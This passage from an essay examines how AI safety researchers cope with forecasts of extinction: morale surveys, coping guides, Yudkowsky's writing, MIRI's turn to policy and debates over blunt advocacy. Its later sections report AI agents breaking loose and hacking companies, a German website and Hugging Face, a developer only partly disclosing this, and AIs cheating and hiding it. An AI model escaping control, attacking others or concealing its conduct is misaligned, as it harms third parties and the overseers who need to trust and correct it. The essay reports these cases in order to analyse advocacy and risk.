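A third problem is that the post presented the forecast and the framing together, so even a complete record of readers' reactions wouldn't show which one caused them. A person who cried over the post might have cried over any believable statement that everyone would soon die. Several readers blamed the wording and suggested replacements, including "die with honor" and "die fighting with dignity". One suggested changing "dignity" to "heroism" throughout, and expected this to improve the post's effect without making it less accurate. That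 prediction could be tested, but it was a guess at the time.

### Surveys of morale

Surveys can at least include people who wouldn't have commented. In 2026, Spencer Greenberg, who runs the self-improvement site Clearer Thinking, described one on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a career-advice nonprofit. His team surveyed people who work on animal welfare, threats to humanity's survival and other causes, and about 60 to 110 answered each question. Most were aged 25 to 45 and had worked in their field for less than ten years.

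Few respondents seemed to have clinical depression or an anxiety disorder, but the typical one picked six psychological challenges from a list. About half (52%) said these challenges harmed their productivity at least moderately, and 45% had considered cutting back or leaving. The most common challenge was difficulty switching off from work (68%), followed by imposter syndrome (60%), burnout (59%), guilt (56%) and anxiety (54%). Only 29% reported hopelessness or depression, and 22% reported a fear of death.

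So the complaints that a forecast of extinction would most obviously cause were among the least common. This is weak evidence that the forecast does less damage than overwork and self-doubt, partly because people who had lost all hope may have already left, and the forecast could itself be why somebody can't switch off. The sample was also small, and the team didn't choose it at random. Even a random sample of 80 people would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way on the 29% figure.

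A participant in a discussion of these results compared them with surveys of academics. In a survey by the journal *Nature*, 51% of about 7,600 postdoctoral researchers had considered leaving because of work-related mental health concerns. In a study of 302 Australian PhD students, 42% often felt like impostors. The questions don't match exactly, but the comparison suggests that long hours, competition and uncertain careers cause much of the strain. The participant said people in AI safety may prefer to blame the importance of their work because that explanation is more flattering.

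Someone objected that AI safety has more money than academia and fewer of academia's problems. The reply was that many AI safety jobs are fellowships that last a few months, after which people have to apply for something else. If this insecurity is the main cause of distress, longer contracts would help more than a better slogan.

A smaller survey in Australia and New Zealand points the same way. It had 37 respondents, of whom 17 worked in AI safety and 20 hoped to. Of the 36 who answered a question about loneliness, 26 felt lonely or disconnected at least sometimes, and 83% of respondents had at least occasional low confidence, self-doubt or fear of failure. The biggest obstacle to their careers was a shortage of well-paid local jobs. (There is also plenty of anecdote. The writer of *What happens after we bring people into AI safety* spent a summer at Constellation, a workplace that many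 AI safety organisations share, and saw "a fair amount of burnout".)

None of these results compares people who expect extinction with people who don't, or people who think in terms of dignity with people who prefer another framing. If a survey found that pessimists had lower morale, that wouldn't show that pessimism was the cause. Ruby points out that predicting doom can make someone depressed, and that depression makes every prediction gloomier.

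The podcast does give a reason to be cautious about the readers the post inspired. Its host, Luisa Rodriguez, felt a kind of high when she first became convinced that humanity was in danger, because she had learned something important and could help. Therapists who treat people in the field told her this is common and that a chronic, low-level state of emergency can follow. Someone who reorganised their life in April 2022 could have been burnt out by the next spring, and their comment would not show it.

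It is also hard to remove the distress without reducing the effort. As one person said in the discussion of Greenberg's survey, people both work hard on AI risk and worry about it because they think the stakes are enormous. A framing could reduce their anxiety by making the danger feel less real, and then they might do less about it.

### The guides to confronting doom

Readers who found Yudkowsky's advice inadequate soon wrote their own. Scammell and DivineMango (2022) collected much of it in *Mental Health and the Alignment Problem*, and added more a year later. They wanted readers to reach a wellbeing that would last even if the probability of solving alignment dropped to zero. They warned that conversations about doom can worsen existing mental health conditions, and told anyone who might be in a crisis to see a professional.

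The advice in the compilation varies widely. Duncan Sabien suggests that people define victory as having done their best with what they had, which is close to Yudkowsky's idea of dignity but without the emphasis on death. Anna Salamon accepts that AI is an emergency but says most people shouldn't exhaust themselves over it, because burning out won't address the problem better than working at a sustainable pace. A writer called Valentine thinks that anyone who panics when a few minutes of rushing can't help has lost touch with reality and should calm down before doing anything else. John Wentworth likes the problem because it looks impossible, much as a climber likes a cliff with no clear path up.

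Scammell and DivineMango end the main part of their list with a passage by C. S. Lewis about the atomic bomb, which Clara Collier read aloud at a community gathering in December 2022. Lewis pointed out that his readers had been sentenced to death long before anyone built the bomb. He hoped that if it came, they would be working, listening to music or bathing the children, not "huddled together like frightened sheep".

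Ruby's *A Quick Guide to Confronting Doom* came out on 13 April 2022, less than two weeks after Yudkowsky's post. It told readers to reach their own conclusions, go easy on themselves and cope in whatever way suited them. It also warned them against rushing into helping and against acting rashly or unilaterally, advice that protects other people as much as the reader. Three years later Ruby still stood by the guide's advice, but no longer thought it a full answer to the "utterly crushing weight" of expecting to lose everything. By then Ruby had become a parent and could not promise that the child would reach adolescence.

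*A Slow Guide to Confronting Doom* compares confronting doom to loving someone with a terminal illness, except that everyone has the illness. Ruby's first step is to let the unpleasant emotions be there, because nearly all of them are tolerable and fighting them makes them worse. The second is to pursue whatever value remains, including good meals, time with family and useful work. Ruby gives the example of a man who couldn't afford to travel the world, so he ate at foreign restaurants in his own city.

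Ruby allows people to change how they feel by correcting a false belief or by improving the world. Ruby forbids deceiving themselves, or keeping so distracted that they might as well not believe in the danger. Ruby also warns against settling into certainty of doom, which can be easier to bear than a small chance of survival because someone with no hope can't lose it when more bad news arrives. Ruby tries to stay uncertain, and suggests 3% or 5% as possible chances of things going well.

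Much of this agrees with the 2022 post. Ruby wants to leave room for miracles, and thinks people should sacrifice less of the present when their work has little effect on the odds. But Ruby asks how a good person would live in such times instead of counting points, and answers that they wouldn't retire to the countryside while there was still some chance. Ruby comments on other people's approaches in a separate piece, *A collection of approaches to confronting doom, and my thoughts on them*.

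Ruby's approach borrows from therapies that teach people to accept painful feelings. Greenberg explains why cognitive behavioural therapy, a more familiar method, can fail here. Its therapists often ask anxious patients to weigh the evidence for their fear, which works well for someone who thinks a friend dislikes them because of an unanswered message. But someone who has studied AI risk for years has already weighed the evidence and found it frightening. *6 non-obvious mental health issues specific to AI safety* gives the example of Bella, a character who becomes more anxious when her psychotherapist treats her fear as irrational.

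In the 2022 thread, a climate activist from Scientist Rebellion described how the movement had tried to deal with despair as a group. Suicidal depression had paralysed so many members that it became "a primary threat to our activism", so the movement set up task forces and training, and members asked each other which kinds of work they could keep up for another decade. The activist said this was succeeding, and that people didn't need optimism to act. This is encouraging for anyone with a bleak forecast, but it is one member's account of their own movement.

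### Yudkowsky's "unteachable" methods

Yudkowsky returned to the subject in December 2025, in *Eliezer’s Unteachable Methods of Sanity*. Journalists sometimes ask how he is coping with the end of the world, and he usually says that he has a great distaste for drama and remembers that it isn't about him. He doubted that a longer answer would help anyone, but Raymond Arnold, another LessWrong writer, persuaded him to give one.

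His first method comes from writing fiction. Going mad as the world ends is a cliché, and he wouldn't write an intelligent character that way, so he chooses not to act that way himself. He says he began making choices like this at about nine, when he decided not to become a type of bitter, clever character from fantasy novels.

The second is to avoid making the story about himself. He spent his teenage years trying to speed up the arrival of self-improving AI, which he now considers a mistake. He reviewed what had gone wrong and changed his policies, but made no great show of remorse, because that would have shifted the focus from the problem to his feelings.

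The third is simply to decide to stay sane. He explains this with a trick for getting out of bed. He pictures himself getting up in a few seconds and lets the picture lead him to do it. The picture feels like a prediction, but he treats it as a plan, so he isn't fooling himself about the odds. He likewise refuses to rehearse falling apart when the news gets worse. He thinks people who keep telling themselves a breakdown would be natural are more likely to have one.

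He doesn't extend this to all suffering. Touching a hot stove hurts whatever a person expects, and he recommends medication for people whose brains are short of a neurotransmitter. But he calls doing crazy things because the world is ending "a skill issue", meaning that people can learn not to.

The two pieces have a lot in common, including the ban on self-deception and the comparison with badly written characters. But in 2022 Yudkowsky gave discouraged people a new goal and a way to earn credit towards it, while the 2025 essay offers neither and is only about how to behave. It also fits awkwardly with the earlier promise that whoever earns humanity one dignity point personally dies with a hundred, because a reader who counts those hundred points is making the end of the world partly about themselves. He once recommended the dignity frame to anyone who shared his forecast, but he now expects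 almost nobody to be able to copy him and tells readers to find their own methods. Bensinger had said much the same about frames in 2022.

Arnold found this helpful because he had noticed a tendency towards melodrama that he could choose to resist. Another commenter thought the essay missed the harder problem of what people should do instead of going crazy if their sense of meaning depends on leaving a mark on a world that will outlast them. The reply was that staying still and dying quietly is better than going crazy, and that anyone who thinks of a better plan can switch to it. This is true, but it is a very low standard, and people who want to know what to work on will get more from the 2022 post.

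The essay also suggests how the guides could do harm. If people fall apart partly because they expect to, a community that keeps describing its forecast as crushing may be teaching newcomers to feel crushed. Yudkowsky's evidence is what he has noticed in his own mind. It doesn't show that depressed colleagues have chosen their condition, and he says that calling something a skill issue isn't telling people to feel bad about it.

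### Facing the forecast before the crisis

An upsetting post may still be worth writing if people in key positions need to get used to the prospect of death before a crisis arrives, as one of Ladish's readers argued. Yudkowsky hinted at this in 2022, when he said that nobody should spring such a thing on people without warning. An engineer who grieved years earlier can go straight to persuading a manager when a model starts behaving strangely, while one who first takes the danger seriously that day has a few hours to grieve, think and persuade.

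Some people seem to be calm for this sort of reason. In *Ozy in Asterisk on coping with AI doom*, Ozy quotes Matthew Gray, a board member of the nonprofit Lightcone Infrastructure. Gray regards ageing, his multiple sclerosis and AI as three terminal conditions, and doesn't worry much about the slower ones. Ozy objected that losing 42 of an expected 47 years would be upsetting. The interviewees answered that a car accident or cancer could always have taken those years, so they were already living with the same problem.

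One of Ozy's readers had no sympathy with this. They took comfort in thinking people would remember their work after their death, and extinction would remove that comfort too. Another reader wondered whether people whose lives had changed so little really believed what they said. Ozy had also sought out calm people, so the interviews show that calm is possible but not how common it is.

Early acceptance probably helps only if the alarm dies down afterwards. Greenberg says hypervigilance prepares the body for drastic action and is unhealthy to stay in. Somebody who hears the forecast in 2022 and checks the news compulsively for four years may reach the crisis more tired than a colleague who never heard it. People who go through this suffer the strain even if the crisis never comes. The argument for early acceptance is most convincing for the few hundred people who might have to make a decision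 in a hurry, and weaker for a frightened student with no plans to work on AI.

### An experiment that could separate the two

Researchers could find out how much of the effect comes from the forecast and how much from the framing by assigning volunteers at random to one of four texts:

| | No special framing | "Dignity" framing |
|---|---|---|
| Roughly even odds of survival | A | B |
| Near-certain extinction | C | D |

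Comparing C with A would show the effect of the bleaker forecast alone, and comparing D with C would show what the framing adds for people who have just read that forecast. Readers of the 2022 post all got D. The two forecasts are close to views held by Christiano and Yudkowsky, so the researchers wouldn't have to invent them. They could also add a fifth text that replaces "dignity" in D with "heroism".

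Mood on the day would matter less than what people did later. The researchers could ask the volunteers after one month and six months how much they had worked, whether they had applied for anything, and whether they were still in the field. They should also give everyone a few flawed plans to assess, because a framing that cheers people up by making bad plans look good wouldn't be worth using. They would need to record each person's mental health and p(doom) beforehand, find out who had already read Yudkowsky, and exclude anyone in crisis.

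The main difficulty is sample size. Suppose the framing shifts motivation by a quarter of a standard deviation, about as much as reading about a peaceful protest shifted opinion in the experiments on activism. By a standard calculation, detecting that shift takes about 250 people in each of two groups. Testing whether the framing's effect differs by the same amount between the bleak forecast and the hopeful one takes about 2,000 people in total, more than the full-time staff of all AI safety organisations, which one estimate put at about 1,100 in 2025. A more realistic study would recruit 500 people who already expect extinction and vary only the framing.

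If the dignity framing helps half of these people and discourages the other half equally, the study will find no average effect, even though the choice of framing matters to all of them. To detect this, each volunteer could try two framings for a month each, in random order, and then repeat both. Someone who did more good work under the same framing both times would have a better reason to keep it than liking how it sounds.

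## Whether speaking plainly about extinction improves the odds

Yudkowsky published his upsetting forecast partly because he thought speaking openly made survival more likely, even if it panicked some listeners. He thought people could act together on an unexpected opportunity only if they trusted what they told each other. He also thought no good plans were left for a panic to disrupt.

But he didn't want to convince everybody. The joke at the end of the post was partly "an easy line of retreat" for readers who might do something rash. He told those who preferred to believe the serious people who said advanced AI was thirty years away to carry on and keep out of the way of the gloomy people. This conflicts with the rest of his argument, because people who can't tell whether a warning is a joke can't act on it. MIRI also lost some trust because of it. Almost two years later, one reader called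 the post a "deceptively dignified" resignation to death, then apologised for the nastiness but pointed out that more people had agreed than disagreed. Someone else replied that the post had been needlessly confusing, but not dishonest.

Readers in 2022 also worried that this tone would repel influential outsiders, and that people who predict doom lose credibility while nothing happens.

People do trust a forecaster less after quiet years, but those years are often weak evidence against the forecast. Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% chance of catastrophe each year and a sceptic gives none. If the forecaster is right, four quiet years still had a 66% chance of happening, so they should move a listener's odds towards the sceptic by a factor of only about 1.5. Quiet years count even less against Yudkowsky's forecast, because it was about what happens once somebody builds an AI far more capable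 than people. But a forecaster who is right about a modest risk will usually look wrong. In *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, Wennerberg (2026) quotes the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris as giving "maybe 20%" to the chance that misaligned AI ends normal life within a year. Even if that figure is right, there is an 80% chance that Shlegeris's warning will look like a false alarm.

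The worry about tone got an early test in 2023, when *TIME* published Yudkowsky's call for a worldwide moratorium, which was the magazine's most visited page for a week. The Existential Risk Observatory, a campaign group, measured the article's effect on readers, and someone from the group called the numbers "actually pretty good". One MIRI supporter still thought the tone wasn't professional enough. Both could be right, since an article can persuade ordinary readers and still put off officials.

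### MIRI turns to governments and the public

In January 2024, Malo Bourgon, MIRI's new chief executive, announced that policy and communications would probably take priority over research. MIRI wanted an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. If governments weren't ready for that, it wanted them to build an "off switch", meaning the laws and technical means to shut down dangerous projects later. In May 2024, MIRI said the objective of its communications was to persuade the major powers to accept a worldwide halt.

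Bourgon explained that MIRI had grown even less hopeful about alignment research, but that people had responded to its warnings better than it expected. The heads of DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI had signed a one-sentence statement that ranked extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. At a Senate forum that Bourgon attended, the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, began by asking everyone for their p(doom). MIRI still thought policy work was very unlikely to save humanity, but more likely to do so than any other plan.

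One MIRI staff member dissented in the announcement itself, arguing that MIRI would achieve more with technical research aimed at government advisers and AI companies. A reader predicted that MIRI would gain little political influence and would put people off technical work.

The new strategy fits Yudkowsky's 2022 reasoning better than it first appears. He wrote then that nobody would listen in the end, and MIRI has more or less conceded that this was too pessimistic. He also wrote that the danger "isn't primarily a social-political problem", since Facebook would go ahead even if more careful laboratories held back. But that example concerns persuading laboratories one at a time, and a halt that every major government enforces would stop Facebook too. The public's reaction was also a positive model violation of the kind he had told people to prepare for, though it came in politics and he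 had been most pessimistic about the technical side.

But a halt would not solve alignment. Soares and Yudkowsky think people shouldn't attempt alignment at their present level of ability. They would use the time to make some humans much smarter, for example by copying their minds into computers, and leave the problem to them. One reader thought this was many decades away, and another worried that a copied mind with superhuman abilities could destroy humanity by accident. MIRI's plan therefore needs people to listen, and then needs governments to agree to a halt and maintain it for a long time. To use invented figures, if there is a 10% chance of an agreement, a 30% chance that it then lasts long enough, and a 50% chance that a lasting agreement leads to a solution, the plan has a 1.5% chance of working.

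Yudkowsky and Soares took their warning to a general audience in September 2025 with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The title is as blunt as anything in the 2022 post, but its "if" leaves open the possibility of preventing such a system, which the post predicted somebody would build. MIRI similarly says in *The Problem* that extinction is the expected outcome of building superintelligence with current methods, but that a sufficiently aggressive policy response could avert it. MIRI's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies release day* (2025) directed readers to reading groups and other ways to help. MIRI researchers have also drafted an agreement for a halt, though they accept that the political will for it doesn't exist yet.

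### Soares on courage

A few months before the book came out, Soares (2025), in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, accused many people who understood the danger, particularly in Washington, of being cowardly about it. He was criticizing what they said. In his sense, it is cowardly to fear extinction but talk only about terrorists using AI to make biological weapons. A person can politely tell a senator that AI is on course to kill everyone, offer to explain why, and still work with the senator on other things.

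Soares gives the example of a dinner with an elected official, where he had encouraged the other guests to speak their minds. The boldest warning any of them gave was that future AIs might help Iran build nuclear material. The official replied that their own worries were much bigger, and that superintelligence could start wiping people out in as little as three years. Soares thinks listeners notice when speakers are ashamed of a belief, and treat it as shameful too. He thinks they also notice when a proposal doesn't match the fear behind it.

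Soares thinks this is what went wrong with SB 1047, a California bill that would have required AI companies to file annual safety reports. He had advised its drafters to write explicitly about extinction. After the governor vetoed the bill, one drafter concluded that it had been slightly too controversial. Soares drew the opposite lesson, because politicians such as Ted Cruz and J. D. Vance still described regulation as a burden on a promising industry. In his view, they had never understood that the bill was about extinction, and nobody who expected everyone to die would ask for annual reports. He admits that he and the drafter each read the veto as support for what they already believed. A commenter suggested instead that politicians judge a bill by its likely effects and care little about its supporters' motives, in which case plainer language wouldn't have changed their minds.

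Soares's newer evidence was the response to advance copies of the book. He and Yudkowsky approached about seven national security professionals. Five gave strong praise, one gave a qualified statement, and one had no time. People they reached through distant acquaintances also responded well, while famous strangers mostly didn't answer. This is encouraging, but people can praise a book about an important subject without supporting a halt. Most elected officials declined to comment, and the members of Congress who praised the book privately would not do so in public.

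Most commenters agreed that people should say what they believe. One, who didn't believe the book's title, pointed out that the advice works just as well for a milder view, such as that the threat is real and society should do more about it. Soares agreed that nobody should fake certainty. He was more worried about people who think the danger is large but ask listeners to care about a tiny chance of something enormous, an argument listeners hear constantly and have learned to ignore. *AI 2027* is a scenario in which AI kills nearly everybody, and another commenter complained that its writers often describe this elsewhere as AI "taking over".

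A critic who often speaks about AI warned that when speakers call a belief obvious and the audience finds it contentious, people wonder whether the speakers take them for idiots. The critic tries to signal which claims are easier to accept. People are more easily persuaded that AI is a huge deal than that an AI might want to take their possessions. Soares accepted this, but thought speakers should begin with what they were sure of, namely that companies are trying to build superintelligence with very little idea of what they are doing.

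One commenter argued that someone who puts the risk of extinction at 25% can't honestly just tell people that the AI race should stop, because at those odds a badly designed halt could make many possible worlds worse. The commenter compared doing so to Iranian leftists saying that the Shah's regime had to go without settling what should replace it. Others replied that people with such reservations often tell outsiders that stopping is naive and forget to add that they would stop if they could. To be candid, these people also have to say which kind of halt they would support.

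One commenter wanted people to show the same courage in condemning those who run, fund and work for AI companies. An Anthropic employee answered that most of them were ordinary or well-meaning people, and that calling them evil would sound false to anyone who met them. Condemning them goes well beyond what Soares recommended. It would also give unstable readers people to target, which warnings about the danger alone do not.

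Another comment on *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* says that being bolder raises the risk of losing the argument but lowers the risk of never having it. Suppose a cautious approach gets a serious hearing from one person in ten and persuades half of those who listen, while a blunt approach gets a hearing from four in ten and persuades a quarter. The blunt approach persuades 10% of people and the cautious one 5%, although the blunt one fails with a larger share of its listeners. Soares's anecdotes suggest that bluntness gets a hearing, but they are weak evidence of how often it persuades.

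### The book after a year

Soares had hoped that politicians, journalists and neighbours might be taking extinction seriously by the end of 2025. In March 2026, the podcast host in the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* thought people had instead started using AI for work, school and children's birthday parties, and had stopped talking about the end of the world. That is only one person's impression, but it came six months after the book's release.

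Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) marked the book's first anniversary on 16 September with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*. They report that the book was an instant bestseller, that its admirers ranged from Whoopi Goldberg to Steve Bannon, and that Representative Brad Sherman held it up in Congress in January. But most of the changes they describe are in AI itself. By March, they write, Anthropic had a model that could hack as well as a nation state. OpenAI's agents began breaking loose in May and were hacking other companies by July. At the end of July, OpenAI came only "kinda-sorta clean" about it.

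Their title is as grim as ever, but they sound less resigned. In his 2022 post, Yudkowsky asked people to find satisfaction in slightly better odds, whatever happened. In the anniversary piece, they gave away 1,000 electronic copies "in celebration of still being alive and fighting" and asked readers to send one to a friend or relative because "we need all hands on deck". That request makes sense only if persuading more people could help.

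### Separating the message from the news

One critic commenting on Soares's post thought Washington had become more receptive "almost entirely as a result of AI capabilities getting better". Soares replied that congressional staff were already receptive in the summer of 2023, and that his dinner with the official came before the impressive new models of early 2025. He also thought stories of AIs cheating and hiding it had mattered at least as much as gains in capability, and that blunt people had spent years telling Congress about them. His timing argument is weaker than it seems, because GPT-4 and the scientists' statement on extinction both came out in the first half of 2023.

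Other reports that plain speaking has changed minds come mostly from people who do it for a living. MIRI wrote in its 2025 fundraiser that several members of Congress had said the book influenced their thinking, and that it "remains to be seen" how far this leads to action. In *Today might be my last birthday*, a campaigner who used to think governments could never be sane enough to intervene now thinks some people in them will listen to scientists. The campaigner credits the scientists' statement, the book's endorsements and Geoffrey Hinton's Nobel Prize. These lend authority to the message, so they may matter more than how bluntly anyone puts it.

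The most concrete result comes from Canada. Ishual (2026), in *You (yes You) might secretly be really good at xrisk advocacy!*, describes running the campaign group ControlAI's work there for about a year. Since July 2025, Ishual has briefed over 135 of the country's roughly 430 federal lawmakers, each for at least half an hour, and over 40 lawmakers now publicly support the group's statement. Public support is better evidence than private praise, because anyone can check it and it may be politically risky to give. But lawmakers who agree to a briefing are probably more interested to begin with. The escapes may also explain some of the support, since OpenAI admitted to them weeks after the statement became public in June 2026, and the count of supporters dates from November.

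The Canadian campaign also doesn't show whether bluntness works better than caution. ControlAI could test this by talking about superintelligence to a random half of the remaining lawmakers and only about biological weapons to the rest, but its staff would then be hiding what they really feared from the second group. A more honest trial could choose at random which lawmakers to brief first and compare them with those still waiting. This would separate the effect of the briefings from the effect of the news.

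In the United States, the incidents alone did not prompt Congress to act. On 4 September 2026, Reuters revealed that OpenAI's agents had also taken over a German website in May. That day, Irwin (2026), in *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount*, reported that most politicians were busy with other things and that the Senate was in recess. The exceptions were Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, who had announced a bill to ban superintelligence.

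Four days later, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years of helping to train large models there and at OpenAI. *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse* (Duncan, 2026) quotes his resignation note as saying that AI developers "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" this decade. By 10 September, lawmakers were demanding action from Congress, and International Business Times' *AI Researcher Warns Humanity Could Be at Risk by 2030* (2026) called his resignation "the latest catalyst". The quick reaction is the best sign that a plain warning can do something the incidents hadn't. But the note came at the end of a summer of alarming news, and lawmakers might have ignored it a year earlier.

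Coxon's words were also not unusual for someone in his position. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, has written that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" and put the chance above 10% within a decade. Wennerberg thinks Hubinger made it sound like a fun fact. Unlike Coxon, who had given up his job, Hubinger still worked for a company building the technology. A commenter on Soares's post had said that working for such a company was a bigger obstacle to being believed than any amount of hedging.

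Some audiences don't believe either kind of speaker. At a talk by the technology critic Paris Marx, Wennerberg asked why people who fear extinction and people who oppose data centres have so little to do with each other, and the audience laughed. Marx has called the apocalypse a "science fictional storyline" that makes AI companies' products look more powerful. Duncan wrote about Coxon's letter mainly to ask whether the community behind such warnings deserves public trust.

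On 30 September, Daniel Kokotajlo told a Senate subcommittee that Anthropic and OpenAI were racing towards superintelligence. Kokotajlo (2026), *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, describes how about a thousand AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and says that companies that automate their research will have groups of agents hundreds of times larger. The attack gave the senators a concrete reason to worry, and Kokotajlo explained why it might be a sign of worse to come. Nobody can say how much of their attention was due to the attack and how much to his explanation.

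It may not make sense to divide the credit between briefings and incidents. Suppose a legislator has a 2% chance of supporting a halt without a briefing or an incident, 4% after a briefing alone, 5% after an incident alone and 20% after both. The briefing seems to add only 2 points if it comes before the incident, but 15 if it comes after. Soares and his critic could then both describe accurately what they saw and still disagree about what changed Washington. This would also fit Yudkowsky's 2022 expectation that honest talk would matter most once something unexpected happened.

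Campaigners still have to decide whether to start before the next incident. *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines* (Jurkovic, 2026) recommends lobbying Congress or the president for a pause if something about ten times worse than the Hugging Face attack happens within six months. Otherwise, Jurkovic would concentrate on the AI companies and California. That may be the best use of very little time, but campaigners who wait for a disaster have to explain the danger to legislators afterwards, and Ishual took 16 months to brief 135 of them.
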